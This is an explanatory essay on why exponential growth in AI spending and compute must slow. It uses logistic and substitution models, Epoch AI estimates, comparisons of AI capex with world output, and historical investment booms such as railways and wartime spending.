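# Why exponential growth in AI spending and compute must slow, and what limits it

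## Exponential and logistic growth, and the quantities that are growing

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown in roughly this way since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over that period. The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centres, now increase their investment by about 70% a year, while the world economy grows by a few per cent.

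A gap that wide cannot last forever, because the money, electricity and chips all come out of totals that grow much more slowly. When growth will slow, at what level, and how abruptly all depend on what limits it and which quantity is being measured, since investment, chips in operation and the size of a single training run do not all grow at the same rate.

### The two equations

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains at any moment is proportional to its size:

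dN/dt = rN

Here N is the quantity, dN/dt is its gain per unit of time and r is a constant growth rate. Over a year N rises by the factor g = e^r, and the doubling time in months is

d = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A factor of 2.5 a year therefore means a doubling every nine months (12 × 0.693 / 0.916). Conversely, a doubling time of d months gives an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/d), so a doubling every seven months is a factor of 3.3 a year. This small difference in doubling time compounds. Over five years, a factor of 2.5 a year multiplies a quantity by 98, while a factor of 3.3 a year multiplies it by 391.

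The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the best-known equation for growth with a limit in 1838, as a model of human population, and later gave its curve the name "logistic":

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling on N, and the term in brackets is the fraction of K still unused. Cook points out in *Exponential growth vs logistic growth* that this term stays close to 1 while N is small, so the curve looks exponential at first. Later the term shrinks toward 0 and the curve flattens into an S.

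Under logistic growth, a quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling and would multiply by 2.5 each year without that ceiling reaches 99% of it in about ten years.

| Year | Logistic: share of ceiling | Growth factor over the next year | Added over the next year (% of ceiling) | Pure exponential from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.46 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.30 | 7.7 | 6.3% |
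| 4 | 28.3% | 1.76 | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 1.43 | 21.5 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 1.21 | 14.9 | 244% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 1.04 | 3.6 | 1,526% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.01 | 0.6 | 9,537% |

The growth factor falls from the first year. The yearly addition rises until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, the inflection point, and then shrinks, because the product N(1 − N/K) is largest at N = K/2. At that point the growth rate has dropped to half of r, so a quantity that started out growing 2.5 times a year is growing about 1.6 times a year. The yearly additions (chips sold per year, for example) would therefore set records for five years while the growth factor fell the whole time. At year two the logistic stands at 5.9% of the ceiling and the pure exponential at 6.3%. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of AI compute, which makes a ceiling hard to infer from early data.

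### Other ways for growth to end

The logistic model makes a narrow assumption about damping, the effect that lowers the growth rate as a quantity approaches its ceiling. It assumes one fixed ceiling, which lowers the growth rate without delay and in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used. Under other assumptions about damping, growth ends differently. Cook calls the model a simple idealization with a single limiting factor and warns that reality can be far more complicated.

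The exponent θ in the equation dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^θ) controls how early growth slows. With θ = 1/4, the growth rate has already fallen by about a third from its initial value when the quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, and the rest of the rise takes a long time. This slower sigmoid (S-shaped curve) suits a limit imposed by rising costs, where each additional unit costs slightly more than the last. Something similar has happened in the market for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year as supply tightened.

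With θ = 10, the quantity still has 99.9% of its initial growth rate at half the ceiling. The larger the exponent, the closer growth comes to continuing at its initial rate until it stops abruptly at the ceiling. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the textbook example of bacteria that multiply until they reach the side of the dish. It adds that the population then levels off along an S-curve if it is lucky and collapses if it is not. Chip purchases would stop growing abruptly at a ceiling only if a fixed quota took effect without prices rising first.

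Growth that has levelled off can resume only if the limit on it rises. Price-performance, the computing power that one dollar buys, has followed this pattern on a small scale. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers turned to the Blackwell generation from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Single data centres may be about to follow the same pattern. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of construction projects implied that this record would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 (one unit equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), stay there until October 2027, and then jump to 3.7 million by January 2028. An observer in the summer of 2027 could easily mistake the pause for a lasting plateau. Even after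 the jump, the record would be below its old trend, at 3.4 times the July 2026 level instead of the nearly six times that steady doubling would give. Developers may still announce sites that are not on the list, however.

Delay can make a quantity overshoot its ceiling and then fall, because growth responds to an earlier level and so slows too late. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson modelled this by replacing N inside the bracket of the logistic equation with N(t − τ), where τ is the delay. The quantity overshoots whenever r times τ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. For a quantity growing 2.5 times a year, a delay of five months is enough. Data centres take far longer than that to build. Epoch AI's timeline for Meta's Hyperion site starts at zero capacity in December 2024 and reaches its projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents three years later. A long delay alone does not guarantee a crash,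 since builders, unlike Hutchinson's populations, can look ahead and cancel projects.

Damping could also act only once, after which growth would continue exponentially at a lower rate. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, another online essay, examines whether AI developers will run short of capital, but does not predict whether a shortage would lead to slower exponential growth or to an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and activity.

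### From money to chips

Money raised is the least precise measure of growth. It comes in irregular rounds, each of which may pay for several years of spending. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI has used a $122 billion fundraise to cover part of a plan for about $600 billion of chips and data centres through the end of the decade. Comparing that round with one year's spending, or with the previous round, would be a poor way to measure the pace of growth. Developers also don't have to raise all the money for their expansion themselves. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure that would cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise themselves.

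Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets. For hyperscalers, it covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Hyperscaler capex has grown fairly steadily, by about 70% a year according to Epoch AI, and the companies' guidance for 2026 suggested similar growth.

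A developer's yearly compute bill is separate from capex, though it covers many of the same machines. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. A cloud company records its spending on chips as capex in the year it buys them, then recovers the money through the developer's rent over several years, so adding capex to compute bills counts the same chips twice. The bills have grown much faster than capex. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

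The compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database measures different chips in H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of each chip by the ratio of its peak rate of 8-bit operations to that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit measures what the hardware could do at full speed, but the useful work people get from it can grow at a different rate. In a result dated 18 November 2026, Epoch AI put one year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times, and growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) at 4.6 times.

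Sales totals also include chips that have not been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running by then; if it takes two, only 12 million were. A lag of a few months makes this much difference because so much of the total was sold recently.

### Flow and stock

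Capex, compute bills and chip sales are flows, measured per quarter or per year. The compute stock is the total accumulated from past flows, minus the chips that owners have retired. People often quote growth rates for the two as if they were interchangeable. In January 2026, Epoch AI described "total available computing capacity" as growing by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. But according to the method Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, that figure came from a trend line through the compute sold in each quarter, which is a flow. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of the same result, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the annual growth factor.

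The newer estimate, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, is more clearly defined. It measures the computing capacity added each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. The older estimate of 3.3 includes that surge and the newer one doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't prove that growth slowed during 2026. Epoch sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, are recorded.

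A stock that has just tripled is compatible with a flow that grows 2.5 times a year, because the stock's growth still reflects an earlier surge in additions. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it ended the year at 20 million H100-equivalents, counting chips sold, then about 13 million of them were new. If additions now grow 2.5 times a year and nobody retires any chips, the stock will grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, and its growth will settle towards 2.5 times a year.

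If additions stopped growing and stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still rise by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. If spending stayed flat instead, the stock would grow faster, because each dollar would buy more compute every year. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, the stock would double in the first year of flat spending and grow by about 74% in the second. Retirements would eventually offset level additions. If chips lasted five years, the stock would stop growing once it reached five years' worth of additions. AI compute would therefore keep growing for some years after AI spending stopped growing.

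### What sets the size of one training run

Training compute is the quantity closest to the models themselves, and three factors determine it:

training compute = yearly compute spending × price-performance × share of the year's compute given to one run

Spending is in dollars, price-performance is in operations per dollar, and the share is a fraction. The terms are multiplied together, so their growth factors multiply too. If a developer triples its spending each year, gets 45% more computing power per dollar and keeps the share constant, it can train a model with 4.35 times as much compute each year. If its spending stayed flat, the increase would be 1.45 times. The developer could grow training compute faster for a while by giving one run a larger share of its compute, but the share cannot exceed 1.

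A training run uses a larger share of the developer's yearly compute when it occupies more of the chips or lasts longer. A run on half the chips uses an eighth of the year's compute in three months and a quarter in six. Suppose that 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days they perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP), somewhat less than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary of known models. In 200 days they perform twice as many with no additional chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, however, attributes the historical rise in training compute primarily to larger machines, which by 2025 held more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

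Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of the chips bought in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, which gives operations per second per dollar of purchase price. The total number of operations a dollar buys also depends on how many years the chips are used and how busy they are kept. The average is weighted towards Nvidia, whose margins are high. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch uses procurement cost, which makes their price-performance look better than it would at the price an outside buyer would pay. The 49% annual improvement is in constant 2025 dollars; in nominal dollars, which companies use to report their spending, it is 45%.

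### Current growth rates

The table gives the latest estimates as of late November 2026. Brackets hold 90% intervals.

| Quantity | Kind | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period and date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | Flow, dollars | about 1.7× | 16 months | recent trend; May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute bill | Flow, dollars | 4× | 6 months | 2023 to third quarter of 2026; 18 November 2026 | Epoch AI |
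| OpenAI's compute bill | Flow, dollars | 3× | 8 months | recent trend; 18 November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Flow, H100-equivalents | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024; 29 October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| World compute stock | Stock, H100-equivalents | about 3× | 8 months | during 2025; May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, constant dollars | Ratio | 1.49× (1.36–1.66×) | 21 months | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
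| Training compute of frontier language models | Operations per model | 5× (4–6×) | 5 months | since 2020; undated | Epoch AI |

Some of these growth rates can be checked against one another. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7 times by a 1.45-fold improvement in compute per dollar gives about 2.5, matching the measured growth in chip sales. The match is partly luck, since capex also pays for buildings and for machines unrelated to AI. By the same calculation, OpenAI's bill, which triples each year, would buy about 4.35 times as much compute each year. Epoch AI's separate estimate of OpenAI's fleet, based on the electrical capacity of its data centres, rises from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or roughly 4 times a year.

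The growth rate of training compute is the least certain of these figures. Developers of closed models have published little about the size of their training runs since early 2025, so the trend since 2020 is based mostly on older models. Estimates over short periods are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. For the longer period from 2010 to May 2024, the estimate was 4.1 a year, with an interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Even so, training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and much faster than the capex that pays for them.

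## The argument that spending cannot outgrow the economy

Of the quantities that are growing in AI, capital expenditure has the plainest ceiling. These purchases are part of what the world produces in a year, so they cannot exceed world output for long. The argument that their growth must slow has four steps:

1. AI spending multiplies by a larger factor each year than economic output does.
2. If both growth rates stay as they are, AI's share of output keeps rising without limit.
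3. The share does have a limit. It cannot pass 100%, and since people also need food, housing and everything else, the real maximum is far lower.
4. The two growth rates therefore cannot stay as far apart as they are now.

AI spending could level off as a share of output and still grow as fast as the economy, currently about 5% a year, with computing power growing even faster. Spending and the economy could also end up growing at the same rate if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

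The gap between the two growth rates can also close gradually. Suppose AI's share of output rises by 62% this year, and each later year's rise, measured in logarithms, is a quarter smaller than the one before. The share would keep rising forever but never exceed 6.9 times its starting level.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the same argument about scientists and research budgets in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). By his reckoning, science had grown exponentially for some three centuries, doubling about every fifteen years, and had become roughly 100,000 times larger. Another hundredfold increase would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and research would cost twice all the money there was. He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about 100 years at fifteen years each.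 Price concluded that growth had to slow and follow a logistic curve, and he took the costly machines and government budgets of "Big Science" as a sign that the slowdown was near.

AI spending is now about one hundredth of economic output, close to the share of the population that scientists made up in Price's argument. But AI's share doubles in months, while the share of scientists took more than a decade to double.

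### How much time is left

Let s₀ be AI's share of output today and s_max the largest share it can reach. Let G be the factor by which AI spending grows each year and Y the factor by which output grows. After t years spending has multiplied by G^t and output by Y^t, so the share is

s(t) = s₀ × (G/Y)^t

Setting s(t) equal to s_max and taking logarithms gives the time until the share reaches its maximum:

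T = ln(s_max/s₀) / ln(G/Y)

If AI spending is 1% of gross world product in 2026 and grows 70% a year while output grows 5%, its share of output is multiplied each year by G/Y = 1.70/1.05 = 1.62. The share then doubles every 17 months. It reaches 10% after ln(10)/ln(1.62) = 2.303/0.482 = 4.8 years, in 2031, and 100% after ln(100)/ln(1.62) = 4.605/0.482 = 9.6 years, early in 2036.

Someone who thinks AI spending could absorb all of world output and someone who thinks it will never exceed a tenth of that output therefore disagree by less than five years about when its growth must slow. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser applied the same kind of reasoning to the cost of training runs, which would have passed US GDP by 2026 if the trend at the time had continued.

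T is the longest that the present growth rates could last under a given ceiling. It is a poor forecast of when they will change, because the strain builds up well before the share reaches its maximum. At a share of 1%, another year of 70% growth in AI spending uses up 14% of that year's increase in world output. The fraction rises with the share, and it reaches the whole of the increase when

s = (Y − 1)/(G − 1) = 0.05/0.70 = 7.1%

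From that point, about four years away, each further year of such growth would shrink spending on everything else in dollar terms. Part of the 5% is inflation, so spending on everything else would begin to shrink in real terms sooner. If real output grows by 3.1%, that would happen in a little over three years, when AI's share reaches about 4.6%. Companies would have to outbid households and governments for more of the world's workers, electricity and materials each year, which would drive up the prices of all three.

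### Checking the inputs

The 1% comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May that worldwide AI capex would approach $1 trillion annualised in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product and 3% of US GDP. World output is just over $128 trillion and US output is $32.64 trillion in the International Monetary Fund's October data, as tabulated in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). With those totals, $1 trillion is 0.78% of world output and 3.1% of US output. Starting from 0.78% makes every date above half a year later.

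Narrower counts of spending give lower shares of GDP. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in June that the largest US technology companies would spend roughly $670 billion this year, about 2% of US GDP. They have since raised their plans. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected by the end of October to spend a combined $720–740 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, adds Oracle and puts the total for the five companies above $800 billion.

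| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Compared with US GDP | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers, full-year guidance (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | 0.57% |
| Four hyperscalers, third quarter times four (Fitzgerald) | $840 billion | 2.6% | 0.66% |
| The same four and Oracle (Van Nieuwerburgh) | over $800 billion | 2.5% | 0.63% |
| All AI capex, annualised (Epoch AI) | about $1 trillion | 3.1% | 0.78% |

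None of the company rows measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the rows leave out buyers such as SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Colossus data centres. The US GDP column only shows scale, because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and buy much of the equipment there.

Output growth of 5% is close to the recent rate. Voronoi's figures show world output rising by roughly $20 trillion since 2023, which is 5.8% a year in current dollars. The IMF's headline forecasts are lower, at 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), but they exclude inflation, which the capex figures include. The choice of growth rate hardly affects the result, since the share would reach 10% in 4.6 years with output growth of 3.1% and in 4.9 years with growth of 5.8%.

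Spending growth matters much more. Fitzgerald estimates that the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, reported an 83% increase, from $113 billion to $207 billion. Most of the difference between the two totals is in Amazon's figure, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases. Both growth rates are above 70%.

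Fitzgerald, however, thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. The forecasting firm Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), expects hyperscaler spending to rise 25% that year, from around $800 billion to $1 trillion. In the table below, spending starts at 1% of economic output, and output grows 5% a year.

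| Yearly growth in AI spending | Share doubles every | Years to reach 3% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 15 months | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 70% | 17 months | 2.3 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 37% | 31 months | 4.1 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 4 years | 6.3 | 13.2 | 26.4 |

If growth drops from 70% to 37%, the share takes almost four years longer to reach 10%, which is nearly as large an effect as a tenfold change in the ceiling. But anyone who expects 37% growth already expects part of the slowdown that the argument predicts, and expects the rest to come later.

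### Possible ways round the limit

GDP is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Statisticians leave out what firms pay one another for inputs, because the price of the finished product already includes it. A chain of payments can therefore add up to more than GDP, and the combined revenues of all companies do. The investor Tunguz (2025) notes in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?* that Walmart's revenue of $648 billion in 2024 equalled 2.2% of US GDP, but most of that money went on to the firms that made the goods.

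AI has long chains of this kind. A customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, and Amazon pays chip makers. Their combined revenues, or the total value of the deals they announce with one another, could exceed any percentage of world output without breaking the limit. The limit does apply to capex, because a chip that a company installs in a data centre is a final purchase and is counted once in world output.

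A country can invest more than its own output would allow if it imports more than it exports, because its total spending equals its output plus imports minus exports. The United States already relies on this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to simulate the United States without the data-centre buildout. He found that the buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman warns that this estimate comes from a single model, and it excludes any productivity gains from AI. Consistent with this, Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off US growth.

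A country can import AI equipment, but another country has to produce it. The IMF's October report attributed more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of AI equipment to the United States and China. It raised its growth forecasts for suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, as Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports. The world as a whole cannot import, so its spending is limited by its own output. World output is 3.9 times US output. Even if the United States could buy everything the world makes, its AI spending could keep growing at a continuous rate of 0.482 per year for only ln(3.9)/0.482, or 2.8, years longer than if it were limited to its own GDP.

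A company that borrows to buy chips gets the money from lenders who could have spent it on something else that year. Unless workers and factories were idle, the loan changes who gets the world's output without increasing it. Furman points out that AI demand arrived when the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. Higher interest rates then hold back other investment, such as housing. AI's rising share of output therefore starts to displace other spending while it is still far below any theoretical maximum.

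A single country can invest more than it saves for as long as foreigners are willing to lend to it. American railroads depended heavily on European investors until 1870, when war between France and Prussia brought two years of turmoil to Europe's capital markets (Fortune, 2026). Large investors such as the Rothschilds would then underwrite American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them.

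The world's wealth is several times its yearly output, but most of it can't pay for AI spending beyond that output because it consists of land, houses and businesses, which nobody can turn into chips. An owner who sells a building to fund a data centre receives money that the buyer would otherwise have spent or invested elsewhere. Society as a whole can draw on its wealth only by using up stockpiles or by letting roads, houses and machines wear out without replacing them.

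Putting off repairs and replacement could free a good deal of output for a while. Gross investment of all kinds, including replacement, is roughly a quarter of world output. If consumption stayed the same share of output, then at present growth rates AI spending would reach 25% of output in 6.7 years, leaving no investment to build or repair anything else.

**Company valuations.** A company's market value reflects many years of expected profit, so the combined value of AI companies can exceed a year's GDP. That value can also fall without any change in production. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, more than the four hyperscalers' capex for all of 2026, though their physical equipment was unchanged. A company can use a high share price to raise money, but the goods it buys with that money come out of the same year's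 output as everyone else's purchases.

High valuations may even tighten the limit. Furman estimates that the buildout and the stock-market boom together raised US GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of the buildout alone, because richer shareholders spent more. At full employment, their extra spending competes with data centres for workers and materials.

The limit applies to dollars, and spending a larger share of output on AI does not always buy proportionally more equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres such as memory chips. To that extent, the rise in AI's share reflects more expensive equipment. When a shortage raises prices, buyers can reach the spending limit sooner and with fewer chips than the growth rates suggest.

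### How large a share is realistic

No one expects AI to take 100% of output, so a more useful guide is how much societies spent on earlier investment booms. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the American AI buildout with these booms, averaging each over its whole length. Between drafts, his estimate for railroads fell from 2.4% of GDP a year in March to 2.2% by September. His estimate for the interstate highways fell from 1.6% to a bit more than 1%, and the one for telecoms rose from 0.8% to a bit more than 1%. The September figures are from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

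Spending in peak years is higher than the average over a boom. Tunguz gives 6.0% of GDP for American railroads in 1870 and 1.2% for telecoms in 2000. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s went at least as high. B. R. Mitchell's 1964 study of railways and British growth, in the *Journal of Economic History*, implies that railway investment took roughly 7% of national income in 1847. Railway investment had fallen by more than half by 1850.

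The two government projects that people most often compare with AI were much smaller. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report by Deborah Stine put both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. Tunguz's figures are about twice as high, at 0.9% and 0.7%, though he also describes them as peak-year spending. His $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, in 2025 dollars, equals about $2 billion at the time, which is what the whole project cost. His $59 billion for Apollo matches NASA's entire 1966 budget.

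Wars have taken a much larger share of the economy. Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998) puts US military spending at 42% of national product in 1943 and 1944, and German spending at 70% in 1943, though Germany took some of that from the countries it occupied. Tunguz gives 37.8% for the United States in 1944, but dividing the two amounts he lists, $63 billion by $175 billion, gives 36%.

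| Episode | Share of national output | Measured over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | peak year | Stine |
| Apollo programme | 0.4% | peak year | Stine |
| US telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% to just over 1% | average | Van Nieuwerburgh; CNA |
| US electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US interstate highways, 1956–1973 | just over 1% to 1.6% | average | Van Nieuwerburgh; CNA |
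| US railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.2–2.4% | average | Van Nieuwerburgh; CNA |
| US AI buildout, 2025–2032 | 3.63% | projected average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US railroads, 1870 | 6.0% | peak year | Tunguz |
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | peak year | Mitchell |
| US military, 1943–1944 | 42% | peak years | Harrison |

In peacetime, investment in a single new technology has peaked at 6 or 7% of a nation's output and averaged much less. At the growth rates used above, AI spending would rise from the hyperscalers' 2.2% of US GDP to more than 7% in late 2028, and would reach the wartime 42% in 2032.

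All these records are national, and a worldwide ceiling should be lower because countries don't all have booms at the same time. The United States and China together produce 42% of world output. If both invested as large a share of their output in AI as Britain did in railways at the peak, and no other country invested in AI, AI spending would be 3.0% of world output. It is 0.78% today, and at 70% growth a year it would reach 3.0% in 2029, 2.8 years from now.

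Van Nieuwerburgh projects what would be the largest peacetime investment boom in American history, but even that would require spending growth to fall by more than half, from 70% a year to 32%. He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts of American data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion a gigawatt. With early spending on sites they will finish later, the total is $10.3 trillion over eight years. Spending would reach that total if it started at about $400 billion in 2025 and grew by a steady 32% a year. If it grew by 70% a year instead, it would total about $39 trillion, including $16 trillion in 2032 alone. That would be some 38% of US GDP, close to the share that the country spent on its armed forces in 1944.

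A spending ceiling based on railways and telecoms may be too low for AI. Those booms ended once the networks were built, whereas AI companies must keep replacing chips. They also hope to sell a substitute for labour, and wages make up more than half of income in rich countries. Some activities have taken very large shares of peacetime output for decades, the clearest case being American health spending, at about 18% of GDP. But that share was 5% in 1960, so it took more than sixty years to grow by a factor of about three and a half. At present growth rates, AI's share of world output would grow by the same factor in two years and seven months. Even if AI could eventually justify spending a fifth of all output on it, nothing in peacetime history suggests that an economy could shift that much spending so quickly.

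The later history of the research budgets Price described also counts against assuming that a share of GDP will climb until it meets a hard limit. American spending on research and development reached about 2.8% of GDP in 1964, the year after his book came out. It fell to about 2.1% by the late 1970s, as the government cut back on space and defence research, and is around 3.5% today. The growth Price described slowed at less than a thirtieth of the hard limit, which is 100% of GDP.

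### Cotra's cap on a single training run

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known AI forecast that puts a number on maximum spending. It estimates when someone will build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computing power, which required a guess about how much anyone would pay.

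Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years before leveling off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She assumed that economy would grow about 3% a year. She chose 1% mainly because the United States had committed resources on roughly that scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and a developer or government that expected transformative AI might do the same. Once spending reaches the cap in her model, the computing power a developer can afford grows only with GDP and price-performance.

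A training run is one purchase, so it is fairer to compare it with the whole cost of the Manhattan Project or Apollo than with the cost in the peak year. The Manhattan Project cost a total of 0.9% of one year's GDP. Apollo cost about $25 billion when annual US output was around $1 trillion, or 2.5%. Cotra's 1% lies between the two. Peak-year spending, which was about 0.4% of GDP for each programme, would support a lower number.

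Her inputs also fit the formula for the time left. With US GDP at about $30.5 trillion in 2025, the cap would have been $305 billion, 305 times the cost of her starting run. A doubling every two years is a factor of 1.41 a year, so

T = ln(305)/ln(1.41/1.03) = about 18 years

and the largest run would reach the cap in 2043. Raising the cap to 10% of GDP would add about seven years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take seven away. If the cost of the largest run tripled every year instead, the climb to 1% would take a little over five years. In her forecast too, the assumed pace of spending affects the date about as much as a large error in the ceiling.

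Worldwide AI capex now equals about 3% of US GDP, which does not exceed Cotra's cap because the cap applies to a single training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 for all its research, training and products, or 0.15% of US GDP. A single run at the cap would cost more than six times that amount. Most of the world's AI chips are used by other companies or for other purposes, so a developer can enlarge its biggest run faster than the industry's total spending grows by using a larger share of those chips.

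## Growth that comes from taking a larger share of a total

Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models. The site has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. The deal didn't add to the world's total compute, because the chips were already running.

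A developer can grow like this only while other companies have chips that it could take over. Its compute is the product of two factors:

developer's compute = world compute stock × developer's share

Making more chips raises the world stock, while deals like the one for Colossus 1 raise a developer's share of it. That share cannot pass 100%, so it must level off even if chip production keeps growing. After that, the developer's compute can grow no faster than the world stock.

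*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that the world's stock of compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would multiply the company's compute by 3.4 each year. Measured in logarithms, a third of that growth comes from the rising share. The company would end 2027 with 15–20% of the world's compute. Starting from 20%, four more years of the same growth would take its share to 100%. The company's annual growth factor would then drop from 3.4 to 2.25, even without any slowdown in chip production.

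### The Fisher–Pry model

A share seldom climbs at a constant rate until it reaches 100%, because less and less remains to be taken. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, built this into a model of how a new product replaces an old one. They assumed that the growth rate of the new product's share, f, is proportional to the share that the old product still has:

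df/dt = r f(1 − f)

This is Verhulst's logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Its solution is simplest when written in terms of the odds, f/(1 − f), which compare the new product's share with the old one's:

f/(1 − f) = f₀/(1 − f₀) × e^(rt)

Here f₀ is the initial share. A share of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, 50% to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. The odds grow exponentially without limit, while the share follows an S-curve towards 100%.

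Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted many replacements very well, including synthetic fibres replacing natural ones and margarine replacing butter. They also assumed that once a replacement is a few per cent complete, it will continue to completion. Looking mainly at products that succeeded makes this assumption easier to believe.

Suppose the leading developers' compute multiplies by a each year and everyone else's by b. The ratio of the two then multiplies by a/b each year, so the leaders' share of total compute follows exactly the same logistic curve, with growth rate r = ln(a/b), even though both groups' compute keeps growing exponentially.

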